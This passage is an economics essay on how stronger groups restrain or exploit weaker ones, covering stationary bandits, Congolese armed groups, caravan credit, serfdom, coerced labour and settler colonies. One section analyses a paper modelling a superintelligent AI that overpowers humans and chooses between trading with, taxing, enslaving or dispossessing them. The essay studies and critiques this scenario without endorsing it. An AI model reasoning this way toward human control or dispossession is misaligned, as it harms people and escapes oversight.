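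## Restraint that serves the stronger group's own interest

Big would still put down the torch if he would lose more than he gained by burning Little. Economists have looked for such losses where warlords, bandits and armed traders dealt with people who could not fight them off. A weaker group may be able to punish theft or move away. If it can do neither, it may produce less after a theft, or refuse to produce anything until someone pays. Any of these responses can restrain a party that has no concern for others, though sometimes only slightly.

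### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China and taxed it heavily for their own profit. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also fought bandits and defeated White Wolf, a roving bandit with a sizeable army. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson (1993) asked in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves.

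His answer begins with the roving bandit, who has no reason to leave anything behind for other bandits to take. People then have little reason to plant or build, and soon there is little to steal. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can do better by taking only part of the output each year. His subjects keep working because they expect to keep the rest. He also has a reason to forbid murder, because each killing leaves him with fewer people to tax.

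*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1998) analyses a ruler who limits his theft because he gains by doing so. Suppose people would produce 100 units if nobody taxed them, and output falls by 1 unit for each percentage point of tax.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler collects | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 25% | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
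| 75% | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A selfish ruler sets the tax at 50%, because any higher rate would shrink output so much that he would collect less. His subjects keep 25 units, and they would keep fewer if taxes discouraged them less. If output were proportional to the fourth root of the share they kept, for example, the ruler would do best with a tax of 80%, which would leave them about 13 units. Their ability to work less when they get less for it protects them, but people close to starvation may not have that ability.

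Olson called the ruler's stake in the country's output an encompassing interest. He compared a ruler with this interest to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, though he did not mention that ranchers also slaughter them, and contrasted him with a wolf preying on elk. A ruler who taxes at 50% gets half of any increase in output, so he will pay for a canal only if it yields at least twice what it costs. He will not build one that yields one and a half times its cost, even though it would benefit the country.

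A ruling group that earns its own living in the country has more to lose from high taxes than an autocrat who only collects them. Olson imagined a country where the revenue-maximizing tax rate is one third, so that the last dollar of tax collected reduces national income by three dollars. That reduction lowers an autocrat's revenue by one dollar, so he breaks even. A ruling majority that earns a third of the country's income also loses a dollar of its own earnings, so it would choose a lower tax.

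All this assumes that the ruler expects to stay. An autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. If he has no reason to care about future output, he behaves like a roving bandit again. He may promise not to, but no court can hold an absolute ruler to his word. Olson thought this gave subjects reason to sincerely wish their king a long life, and to accept dynasties even though a king's son is rarely the best person for the job.

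### Taxing and pillaging in eastern Congo

In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government has lost control of large areas, dozens of armed groups have run villages and mines for their own profit. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, collected yearly data on 650 locations there. In 2000, speculation about a new PlayStation console raised the price of coltan, an ore used to make it, from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Armed groups responded by settling at coltan mines, where they taxed the output and provided protection.

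When the price of gold rose some years later, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived. A miner can hide a day's gold more easily than bulky coltan, so the groups sold work permits and taxed households and food markets. Being able to hide output mainly changed the way people paid.

The effects on welfare fit Olson's theory less well. Households gained from a stationary bandit if it was a popular militia or a Congolese army unit, but not if it was an armed group from outside. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the gains to groups whose aims included the population's well-being, but Olson meant his argument to hold even for bandits without that aim.

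*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) tests how expecting to stay affects a group's restraint. It studies the FDLR, a notoriously brutal group formed by former Rwandan soldiers and militia members who had taken part in the 1994 genocide. The FDLR had weak ties to the Congolese population, so kindness is an unlikely explanation for its restraint. In 2007 and 2008, it controlled most of the chiefdom of Basile, where it collected about $500 a year in poll tax from the average village and took about $83 by pillage.

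In 2009, Congolese and UN soldiers drove the FDLR out of villages it had been taxing and into a nearby forest. The FDLR could no longer tax the villages, but the army was too weak to stop it from raiding them. Its pillaging rose by 350% there and did not change elsewhere in the sample. Henn and colleagues found that retaliation, fighting with the army and a general change in the group's strategy did not explain the increase. One former fighter said that when his group expected to lose a village, "we make sure to steal as much as possible".

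This is good evidence that secure control can restrain a group that has little sympathy for the people it rules, though it comes from one group and one military operation. It is weaker evidence that people live well under such control. Residents considered their security effective in 22% of the villages the FDLR ruled, compared with 38% of the others, though the FDLR's villages were also more remote. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, a later version of the study by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, reports that the state could avoid the plunder by negotiating with rebels, but that doing so damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

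### Who keeps the gains from order

Even a ruler who ends banditry may leave producers no better off. In Skaperdas's (2011) model in *Proprietary Public Finance*, people divide their time between producing goods and guarding them. With no ruler, half the population become bandits, and everyone ends up with a quarter of what one person could produce working full time. A single ruler who hires guards can eliminate banditry and raise total output by 60%. He takes the whole increase, and producers still get the same quarter, because that is the amount they can keep from him.

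If the ruler is better at taking goods than the bandits were, producers may get only about 0.15. They spend more time hiding their goods from him, so output is lower than under a less grasping ruler. The ruler's profit is only slightly higher, but he would refuse to limit his taxes even if he could make a binding promise to do so. In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Moselle and Polak (2001) likewise find that such a state can leave people worse off than anarchy or organized banditry would. The state provides the public goods that increase its revenue, which are not always the ones that benefit its subjects.

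So Olson's conclusion that order benefits the weaker group holds only if the new ruler takes less than the group would have lost to bandits and reduced output. This seems to have been true of Feng's subjects, but a ruler who gains by staying may still leave his subjects worse off than the bandits did.

### Traders who had to pay first

Olson's ruler holds back because he will be there next year. In *Trading with Bandits*, the economist Peter Leeson (2007) studied a harder case, in which the stronger party comes and goes. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans of middlemen travelled from the Angolan coast into the interior of west central Africa for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. The middlemen controlled the supply of guns, the villages were mostly unfortified, and the villagers could not easily chase robbers back to the coast. Leeson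 points out that a boycott would have been useless, because a caravan could rob people who refused to trade.

The villagers controlled how much they produced. Suppose a caravan earns 3 by staying at home, 5 by trading and 8 by plundering a village with a large stock of goods. If the villagers have only enough to live on, plundering them yields just 1 after the cost of the journey. The caravan will therefore plunder a well-stocked village, since 8 is more than 5. If the village has almost nothing, the caravan does better at home, so the villagers are safe but neither side gains from trade.

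Credit solved this problem. The villagers kept few goods in stock, and the middlemen paid in advance and collected the goods later. The middlemen could not steal the ivory in the meantime because the tusks were still on the elephants. Waiting for the goods reduces the value of the trade to a caravan from 5 to 5*d*, where *d* is the caravan's discount factor. Lending is better than staying at home if 5*d* is greater than 3, so *d* must be above 0.6. In general, *d* must be greater than *H*/*E*, where *H* is what the caravan earns at home and *E* is what it earns by trading.

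Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. Henrique Augusto Dias de Carvalho wrote that a trader was "forced to give credits" if he wanted any success in the region. Paul Pogge described buyers who paid hunters for a certain number of tusks and then waited months or years for them. The advances were mostly goods that people used up quickly, such as alcohol, cloth and tobacco, so a caravan could not take them back on its next visit. The debts also gave middlemen a reason to protect villagers from other caravans, because the villagers had to be alive and healthy to collect the ivory.

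These reports show that credit was common, but not that villagers kept their stocks low because they feared robbery. Pogge wrote that people were little inclined to gather goods unless paid in advance, and hunters might have wanted to be paid first even if every caravan had been peaceful. The timing of the credit is better evidence. Travellers rarely mention it in the first half of the century, when the caravans mainly wanted slaves, but often mention it after Angola abolished the slave trade in 1836 and ivory, rubber and wax grew in importance.

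Villagers could protect their rubber by leaving it in the forest until someone paid for it, but caravans that wanted slaves could still seize the villagers themselves. Suppose a village's people and livestock make plundering it worth 4. Then only caravans with a discount factor above 0.8 will trade, and one with a discount factor of 0.7 will attack this village while trading peacefully with a poorer one. Leeson argues that vulnerable villages charged patient caravans a tribute to help cover the losses that impatient ones caused. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values trade on credit at 4.5, which is 0.5 more than plunder, so it would pay up to 0.5 in tribute to trade.

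Being in debt was dangerous too. When one chief could not repay the trader Hassani, Hassani took ten men and ten goats. Leeson treats the fear of such raids as enough to make villagers keep their promises. But his model assumes they benefit equally from an advance whether or not they then collect the ivory, so it ignores the work they avoid by breaking the promise. They have a selfish reason to keep it only if a raid would hurt them more than doing the work.

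Credit did not guarantee villagers a good price either. Leeson notes that a caravan with no competitors could have paid them barely more than the least they would accept. Some villages evidently did much better, since one explorer complained that people who already had plenty of cloth asked more than he could afford.

### Four checks on a superintelligent AI

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies these ideas to an AI that is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. He argues that its behaviour would depend on its incentives, as a warlord's does, whereas many writers on AI risk expect such an AI to destroy humanity. In his example, the AI's goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. He gives the humans less power in each successive version.

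At first, humans can still punish the AI by taking back stolen zinc and cutting its access to electricity or computers. The AI prefers stealing to trading but prefers trading to being punished, so it will trade if it expects humans to punish theft. As in the game of taking and resisting, the threat is believable only if carrying it out harms the humans less than putting up with the theft. Thompson accepts that humans might sensibly tolerate some minor thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

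Next, Thompson supposes that punishment no longer works but equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. Humans cannot stop their local AI from stealing, but they can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. If they leave for good after a large theft, a patient AI will take only as much as they will tolerate. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". Leeson explains that the threat to leave works when the stronger party has to stay in one place and the weaker one can move.

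Skaperdas gives reasons to doubt that rivalry between rulers protects people. A ruler can attract settlers with low taxes and raise those taxes later, because nobody can enforce his promise. Rulers compete by fighting over territory as well as by offering better terms. In his model, if becoming a ruler costs nothing and force is effective enough, half the population produces, an eighth works as guards and three eighths fight for one ruler or another. Total output is then no higher than with no rulers. He is also sceptical of threats to punish someone forever, because the offender can apologise and suggest starting again, and both sides may gain by agreeing.

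In the third version, humans have nowhere to go. Their remaining protection is the AI's own interest in what they will produce later. Each period, the AI can either tax humans, which brings in *T*, or steal everything, which brings in *S* once and a smaller amount, *s*, in every later period, because people who have lost everything produce less.

The value of taxing forever is *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *d*). The value of stealing is *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Taxing is therefore at least as good when

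*T*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI taxes when *d* is at least 0.5, because stealing would gain it 4 immediately but lose it 4 in every later period. If *s* is 5, stealing gains it the same 4 but loses it only 1 in each later period, so *d* has to be at least 0.8. The condition in the second version has the same form, where *s* is what the AI can still take after people have moved away.

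In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take human output and cannot count on future taxes. Humans respond as Leeson's villagers did, by producing only what they need until the AI pays in advance. If trade is worth *E* to the AI and ignoring humans is worth *I*, the AI pays in advance when *d* is at least *I*/*E*. With the caravan's figures, *I* = 3 and *E* = 5, the threshold is again 0.6. A less patient AI ignores the humans, who then live at subsistence. The AI must still return for the zinc, so the arrangement would not work for a party with literally one chance to act.

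Thompson's payoffs imply that humans are better off in this case than under taxation, though he describes them as worse off. Humans who sell on credit to a patient AI receive the full benefit of trade, whereas taxed humans lose something in every period. Villagers may similarly have been better off facing a caravan that soon had to leave than living under a permanent tax collector. Their advantage depended on the caravan's inability to stay and make them work.

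### When patience is not enough

The threshold for taxing depends heavily on the payoffs, as a few variations show.

| Gain from stealing everything (*S*) | Gain from taxing (*T*) | Gain from stealing in later periods (*s*) | Lowest *d* at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 6 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | None |

In the first row, the AI takes nearly everything through taxes, so it gives up little by not stealing and needs hardly any patience. Restraint is thus easiest to sustain when it leaves the weaker side with the least. In the row where *S* is 50, humans own a large stock of wealth, such as machines or stored metal, that the AI can seize at once. Like the villagers' livestock, this wealth already exists, so humans cannot protect it by refusing to produce.

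Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. But a backup does not ensure that the AI will keep control of its territory. In Henn and colleagues' simple model of bandits, a higher chance of losing a village makes it profitable to take more now. If a ruler values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's but has only an even chance of still being in power, *d* is in effect 0.45, so he steals in the case where the threshold is 0.5. The FDLR switched from taxing to pillaging for this reason, although its members' lifespans had not changed.

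Rivals can therefore strengthen one of Thompson's checks by giving humans somewhere to go, but they may also weaken another by making each AI less certain of keeping what it controls. Skaperdas adds that patience can make conflict worse, because a ruler who cares about the distant future has more to gain from conquering a neighbour permanently. A patient AI might also want zinc immediately to invest it. If it could turn one unit into two by next year, a unit next year would be worth only half a unit now.

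The payoffs may be wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), doubts that rulers such as Stalin and Mao behaved like profit-maximizers, as Olson's argument largely requires. A ruler who fears revolt may prefer his subjects poor and disorganised even if they pay less tax. If keeping prosperous subjects under control costs 5 per period, *T* falls from 6 to 1. This is less than the 2 he could get by stealing from ruined subjects, so no amount of patience would make him tax. An AI might reason the same way if it thought prosperous humans could build a rival.

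Thompson's assumption about the value of trade also changes from one version to another. When he discusses taxation, he assumes the AI would gain less by trading than by robbing people it has already impoverished. When he discusses credit, he assumes trading is worth more than robbing people who produce only enough to live on. Each assumption may suit some situations, but an AI for which the first is true would have no reason to pay in advance, so humans who lost the protection of the third check could not simply fall back on the fourth.

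The most important assumption is that the stronger party wants what the weaker one produces. Thompson writes that the worst outcome happens only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. The last row of the table shows another way to reach it. Suppose the AI could use the humans' land and energy to produce 7 per period without them, while taxing them would bring in 6. Then it would gain from dispossessing them both now and in every later period, so the more it values the future, the stronger its reason to do so.

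Thompson gives an argument from comparative advantage that human work would remain useful, and suggests that humans could bribe an indifferent AI to do less harm. Both require humans to have something the AI would rather receive than take or make for itself.

### Restraint that is compatible with slavery

Olson's ruler and Thompson's AI hold back only when taking more would leave them worse off. Thompson suggests that an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, since people who trusted such a promise would produce more. Olson's doubt about absolute rulers applies even more strongly here, because the AI would be strong enough to break its promise whenever it would gain by doing so, and people deciding whether to build a factory would know that.

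Thompson also finds that his model applies unchanged if the AI enslaves humans. The AI would own its workers' output without paying a market wage. If it were patient, it would feed them, treat their illnesses and educate them as far as this increased what it could extract over time. He regards the AI's self-interest as a "shield against gratuitous cruelty".

These incentives discourage only gratuitous harm. An owner avoids injuries that reduce output but has the same reason to inflict any that raise it. The owner would also stop feeding workers who had become too old or ill to repay the cost of their food.

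## Forced labour and the weaker group's outside options

In 1550, Russian peasants could still leave their landlords. By 1650 they were serfs, tied by law to an estate and its owner. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar used this change to ask when people who want labour pay for it and when they force others to supply it.

Moscow fought long wars in this period and could not pay its soldiers from taxes. It gave them land instead and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But peasants were scarce relative to land, especially after Russia began to conquer the Volga region in 1552 and many of them moved there for the better soil. Great landowners lured others away with privileges and protection. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually stopped peasants from moving.

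Suppose a family can grow 10 units a year on free land and needs 4 to survive. Nobody will work for a landowner who pays less than 10, so he cannot make a profit. If the government gives all the land to landowners, peasants have to work for one of them, but the landowners will still bid the wage up to nearly 10. A landowner can pay 4 and keep 6 only if the government also forbids peasants to move. Domar concluded that of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously".

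Both the northern and southern United States had free land. The North had free farmers but few large landowners, while the South had large landowners, who used slaves. By 1300, western Europe had so many people that land was scarce. Landowners there could live on rent without binding workers to the land, and serfdom was declining.

Domar did not explain which of the three would be missing. That depended on politics, since free land leads to family farms unless a government is willing and able to stop workers from leaving. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* formalizes his argument and makes the outcome also depend on farming technology and on who owned the land at the start.

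Serfdom did not return to western Europe after the Black Death of the late 1340s. Under Domar's hypothesis it should have, because the plague left far more land for each surviving worker, and he admitted that the hypothesis was of little value there. He wondered whether English landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but exports of English wool fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400. He thought it more likely that the landowners could not agree, because those who had lost many peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates, while those who had lost few wanted to stop theirs from leaving.

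Other historians argue that the labour scarcity after the plague instead weakened serfdom, because empty farms gave peasants somewhere else to go. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* summarises their view. Scarcity makes labour more valuable to employers but also gives workers better alternatives, and Domar's model cannot determine which effect is stronger.

### Why coercion goes with hard work

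A worker's outside option is the best alternative open to her if she leaves. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) treats coercion as a way of making that alternative worse. In the model, the worker owns nothing. The employer decides how much to spend on "guns", a term that covers guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts, and offers her a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. She either accepts and chooses how hard to work, or refuses and gets her outside option minus the harm the employer does to her as she leaves.

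Suppose a worker who tries hard succeeds 80% of the time. She needs 2 to make up for the effort, and she could get 2 elsewhere. She will try hard only if success leaves her at least 5 better off than failure.

1. Without coercion, the employer offers 5 for success and nothing for failure. She gets 4 on average, or 2 after subtracting her effort, which is just enough to make her accept.
2. The employer then buys one unit of coercion, so that leaving would give her only 1.
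3. He cuts the wage for success to 4 and adds a punishment that costs her 1 when she fails. Success is still worth 5 more than failure, so she works as hard as before. She ends up with 1, and has no reason to leave.

The employer saves 1 whenever the worker succeeds. She succeeds 80% of the time, so he saves 0.8 on average. If he wanted only half-hearted work that succeeds 40% of the time, the same unit of coercion would save him 0.4 on average. An employer who wants hard work therefore spends more on coercion. Coercion in turn reduces what he must pay for success, so he demands more effort.

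The example also shows why coercion is wasteful. The worker loses 1, while the employer gains 0.8 before paying for the guards. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in their model coercion always lowers the two parties' combined welfare, even though it makes people work harder. They use this to reinterpret the historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's well-known finding that slaves in the American South were highly productive. We would expect coercion to produce high productivity, so the finding does not mean that slavery was efficient.

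If the worker's outside option improves from 2 to 3, the employer has to raise the wage for success by 1. This costs him 0.8 on average if he wants hard work but only 0.4 if he settles for half-hearted work. He therefore asks for less effort, which makes coercion less valuable to him. In the model he hires fewer guards, although one might expect him to hire more to keep a worker who has a better alternative. The worker gains both from the better alternative and from the reduced coercion.

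More productive employers coerce more, because a worker's success is worth more to them. A coerced worker is therefore better off with a less productive master, and a market in slaves harms slaves by moving them to more productive owners. Coerced workers also have a reason to learn skills that would help them elsewhere and neglect those that only their master can use. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that these incentives explain why coercion is common in work that mainly takes effort and rarer in work that takes care or specialised skill.

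These results hold only if the employer cannot dictate effort directly and the worker has no money to forfeit. Otherwise, the amount of coercion would not depend on the worker's outside option. The model also assumes that employers do not compete for workers, which fits serfs tied to an estate better than the peasants whom Russian magnates were luring away.

Scarce labour can increase or reduce coercion because it raises both the price of what workers produce and the value of their outside options. Suppose a worker's successful output sells for 10 and her outside option is worth 3, a difference of 7. If a plague raises the price to 14 and the outside option to 5, the difference grows to 9 and coercion increases. If it instead raises the price to 12 and the outside option to 8, the difference shrinks to 4 and coercion falls.

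Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this could explain why western and eastern Europe diverged after the plague. In the west, survivors had much better alternatives, including towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western buyers wanted its grain. When its population fell, landowners therefore had more to gain from forced labour, and peasants had few places to escape to. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by measuring prices and outside options in the two regions.

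### Planters after the end of slavery

Slavery ended in Britain's Caribbean colonies in 1838. In Barbados and Antigua, planters owned nearly all the land and expected little to change, since former slaves would have to go on working for them. Planters elsewhere expected to be ruined. In many colonies, at least half of the former slaves left the plantations within a few months, and wages rose sharply. By 1848, wages had fallen back to their level before emancipation.

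Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, describe how planters used the law to bring this about:

- They evicted workers who left in mid-season or refused the long hours of the harvest, when a week's work could reach 90 hours, and destroyed their crops.
- Colonial governments held back public land or sold it only in large lots, and often taxed small plots more heavily than big estates. The Crown owned 83% of Trinidad and kept it off the market until large numbers of indentured workers had arrived from India.
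- Magistrates, many of them former plantation overseers, treated trespass as theft, so a peasant could go to prison for setting foot on an abandoned estate.
- Several colonies paid to bring in indentured workers, and many restricted emigration.

Planters also put social pressure on one another not to sell land to former slaves. Olivier (2018) adds that Jamaica's planters manipulated public investment to influence wages, and that investment rose significantly after Britain abolished their assembly in 1866. Most of these measures made it harder to live by anything other than plantation work, rather than ordering people to do it.

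Between 1838 and 1913, the price of sugar fell by three quarters, yet wages across the 14 colonies Dippel and colleagues studied did not follow it. The fall should have lowered wages because planters had less reason to hire, but Dippel and colleagues argue that it also weakened the planters. Coercion became less profitable, planters had less money and influence to use for it, and abandoned estates gave peasants more land to occupy.

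Sugar still made up 85% of exports from Barbados 30 years after emancipation. In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes destroyed the plantations, and sugar was too cheap to make rebuilding worthwhile. Many planters left, and former slaves raised livestock on their own small plots. Although demand for plantation labour had collapsed, wages in the Virgin Islands rose by a factor of about 2.7 relative to those in Barbados within 20 years. Imprisonment rose in Barbados and fell in the Virgin Islands.

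Dippel and colleagues used sugar's share of exports as a measure of the planters' power to separate the two effects across all the colonies. They estimate that wages fell by 24% where sugar kept its share, and that wages rose by 20% and the imprisonment rate fell by 53% where sugar disappeared.

Low coercion might have caused sugar to decline, rather than the reverse. Dippel and colleagues therefore looked at the part of the decline that hurricanes and land quality could explain, and got similar results. New crops such as cocoa might have raised wages by themselves, but the results changed little after allowing for the prices of each colony's exports. Imprisonment is a cruder measure, because the figures don't record why people were imprisoned. At least in Grenada, two thirds of court cases between 1850 and 1890 involved these coercive laws.

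### Prosecutions in Britain and a labour draft in Peru

Until 1875, a worker in Britain who broke an employment contract committed a crime. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, found that prosecutions increased when the prices of textiles, iron and coal rose and employers needed more labour. Employers were using the courts to keep workers who could have earned more elsewhere.

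After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, and wages there also responded more strongly to booms. This fits the idea that the law had kept wages down by blocking workers' outside options.

The evidence on prosecutions is less secure than it first appeared. In *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* (2024), Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues reproduced all the original regression tables, but the results held up in only half of their further checks. The results depended on whether they compared these prosecutions with prosecutions for other offences, and whether they allowed for events that affected a whole region in a given year. A success rate of half is about average for the journal that published the original study. Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025)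 quotes a mean of 51% for 17 of the journal's papers.

Spain's rulers in Peru faced a labour shortage of the kind Domar had in mind. In the 1550s, free workers produced large amounts of silver at Potosí, but epidemics then reduced the population and raised wages. To restore production, the Crown introduced a draft called the *mita* in 1573. It required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica, in some cases 1,000 kilometres away. The Crown also restricted large private estates in the drafted districts because it did not want to compete with them for workers. Anyone who fled gave up their land and community, and either paid extra taxes elsewhere or became attached to an estate.

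Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of a stretch of the labour draft's boundary where altitude, ethnicity and earlier tax rates were similar. In 2001, nearly two centuries after the draft ended, households on the drafted side consumed about 25% less. Stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among children on that side. The consumption estimate is similar in size but not statistically significant when Dell controls for location most flexibly. The evidence on children's heights is stronger and covers about four times as many districts.

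But Dell's comparison is between the drafted districts and an area where large estates with their own attached workers had become common, not between forced and free labour. The estate owners had secure rights to their land and successfully lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use. In the drafted districts, the Peruvian government abolished communal landholding soon after the draft ended but did not give peasants titles they could enforce, and many lost their land. Dell's results therefore suggest that the draft left people worse off in the long run than the estates did, but they cannot show how either group would have fared as independent farmers with secure land. People fleeing the draft may also have caused some of the difference, if those who left were more skilled or stronger than those who stayed.

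### What ended coercion, and what replaced it

Slavery can survive even when free labour would produce more. Suppose a free worker produces 12 and earns a wage of 9, while a slave produces 8 and costs 3 to keep. Freeing the slave would raise output by 4 but cut the employer's profit from 5 to 3. Domar's general rule is that an owner keeps his slaves unless freedom would raise their output by more than it raised their cost.

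In this example, the worker would gain 6 from freedom and could in principle compensate the owner for his loss of 2. But a slave has nothing to pay with, and an owner who can seize any savings she has doesn't need to sell her freedom to get them. When Britain abolished slavery, it compensated the slave owners.

Domar therefore doubted that economic progress would end slavery by itself. Better machines might raise a free worker's wage as much as her output, and the cotton gin made American slavery much more profitable. He thought population growth would end slavery more reliably. Once free workers are so numerous that they will work for little more than subsistence, there is no point in owning slaves, who then become free "provided they stay poor". The planters of Barbados expected roughly this from emancipation.

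The *mita* ended in 1812, when the silver had run out. The British government abolished slavery in its Caribbean colonies, but the coercion that followed weakened most where the sugar industry failed. In Britain, coercion of workers continued until Parliament changed the law. None of these employers gave up coercion because they found free labour more profitable.

Coercion also returned under new laws. In England, where serfdom did not come back after the plague, the Statute of Labourers of 1351 punished farm workers who left before their term was up. Naidu and Yuchtman explain in their appendix that later laws extended criminal penalties to workers in new industries. Steinfeld (2001), in *Coercion, Contract, and Free Labor in the Nineteenth Century*, argues that modern free wage labour began only in the late nineteenth century, when legislation limited how employers could enforce contracts.

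Caribbean planters needed only about ten years to replace slavery with evictions and trespass laws. They still owned the land and dominated the legislatures and courts. These cases can't show how often abolition fails in this way, because economists chose them to study coercion. But they do suggest that freeing workers changes little if their former masters can still close off the alternatives. Even in the Virgin Islands, where many planters had left, the government doubled the tax on livestock, the former slaves' main business, in 1853. The increase led to a major riot, and the authorities imprisoned many people.

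## What happens when the stronger group has no use for the weaker

The planters of Barbados made it hard for former slaves to live anywhere but on a plantation, because the planters needed workers to cut sugar cane. A stronger group that needs no workers has no such reason to keep the weaker group close, or even alive. How it treats the weaker group depends on whether that group occupies something it wants, and on how hard the group would be to remove.

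Suppose a weaker group lives on land worth 10 to the stronger group, and driving it out would cost 6. The stronger group then gains 4 by taking the land. If the weaker group also did work worth 5 to the stronger one, removing it would produce a loss of 1, so its labour would protect it. A group that does no useful work can still protect itself if it can raise the cost of removal to 12, but only until better weapons reduce that cost or the land becomes valuable enough to justify it. If the land is worth nothing to the stronger group, even an easy removal is wasted effort, and the stronger group will likely neglect the weaker one. It may still harm the weaker group through that neglect, for example by damming a river upstream without considering who drinks from it.

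### Colonies that wanted land

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe drew a similar distinction between two kinds of colony. Some colonisers lived off the work of the people they conquered, as the Spanish did in Peru. Settler colonies, he wrote, were "not primarily established to extract surplus value from indigenous labour". The settlers wanted the land, and the people on it were in the way. Wolfe concluded that such colonies set out to eliminate native societies, through expulsion and forced assimilation as well as killing. He considered this a lasting principle of settler society rather than a single event.

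Settlers in the United States mostly had no use for Native Americans. They wanted land, and they did the work themselves or used slaves from Africa. Yet for decades their government usually acquired land by treaty. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney tried to explain why in a 1994 article. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* describes the problem as one in which settlers held royal charters to land that tribes could credibly claim, and each side had to decide whether to press its claim or give way.

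If such negotiations fail, the alternative is war. War is expensive, so both sides can gain from a sale, but the government will pay no more than a war would cost it. In the example above, the tribe can get at most 6 for its land. If the cost of war falls to 2, so does the highest possible price. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) studied the terms of these treaties and concluded that the government did use its military superiority to pay less.

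Treaties with Native Americans far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Anderson and McChesney connect the change to the standing army that the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Afterwards, other people bore most of the cost. If a war costs 12 and the settlers pay only 2 of it, they will want to fight for land worth 10, even though the country as a whole loses.

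The timing fits, but other things happened in the same decades, including the discovery of gold in the West and the spread of settlement onto the Great Plains. Counting treaties also makes the earlier period look gentler than it was. In 1835, a small Cherokee faction signed the Treaty of New Echota without the approval of the Cherokee government, and three years later the army used it to expel the whole nation.

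Cattle stations in the Kimberley, in the far north of Western Australia, are a harder case for Wolfe. Australia was a settler colony, but Kimberley station owners depended on Aboriginal labour well into the 1960s. The historian Skyring (2009) calculates that in 1951 most Aboriginal stockmen received about 7% of the legal wage for other station workers, which saved the owners a little over 500 pounds a year on each man. State law had long penalised workers who tried to leave, and in 1925 the official in charge of Aboriginal affairs called the system "semi-slavery". But many of the stations were on the workers' traditional country, and whole families could stay there as long as the owners needed the workers.

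A 1967 decision gave Aboriginal workers in the Kimberley equal wages, phased in from December 1968. Many stations then kept only the younger skilled workers and their immediate families. In January 1969, managers from Christmas Creek station left truckloads of people at Fitzroy Crossing, where they lived in a refugee camp. The arbitrators must have expected workers to lose their places on the stations. *Equal wages, 1963–66* reports that when they heard the equal wages case in 1966, they accepted evidence that many employers expected to switch to white labour. Their judgment, quoted in the National Museum of Australia's *1968 equal wages decision*, delayed the change partly to give employers time to make that switch.

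Skyring objects to the conclusion that equal wages were bad for Aboriginal workers. Low pay was only one of three subsidies that the owners lost within a few years. The government raised their very low land rents by 300% in 1969. The owners had also been keeping the pensions that the federal government had paid to elderly Aboriginal residents since 1960. One station received $30,268 in six years and gave the pensioners none of it. The owners had been able to run neglected, unproductive stations because others paid for them.

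In the Kimberley, then, the same owners exploited people and later expelled them. Wolfe's distinction is more useful for describing what a stronger group wants at a given time than for sorting colonies into two kinds. It also does not explain why colonisers killed off workers they depended on. *Extractive Labor* (2024), which compares early colonial Peru with what is now the United States, argues that they did so because they treated those workers as disposable.

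An owner could profit from working people to death if replacements are cheap enough. Suppose a well-treated worker earns an owner 3 a year, and an overworked one earns 8 but dies after three years. Overwork brings in 15 more over those three years, so a selfish owner chooses it whenever a new worker costs less than 15. The mines of Potosí got replacements from the labour draft. A group's usefulness may therefore do little to protect any particular member if the stronger group can easily replace that member.

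### Governments that live on oil

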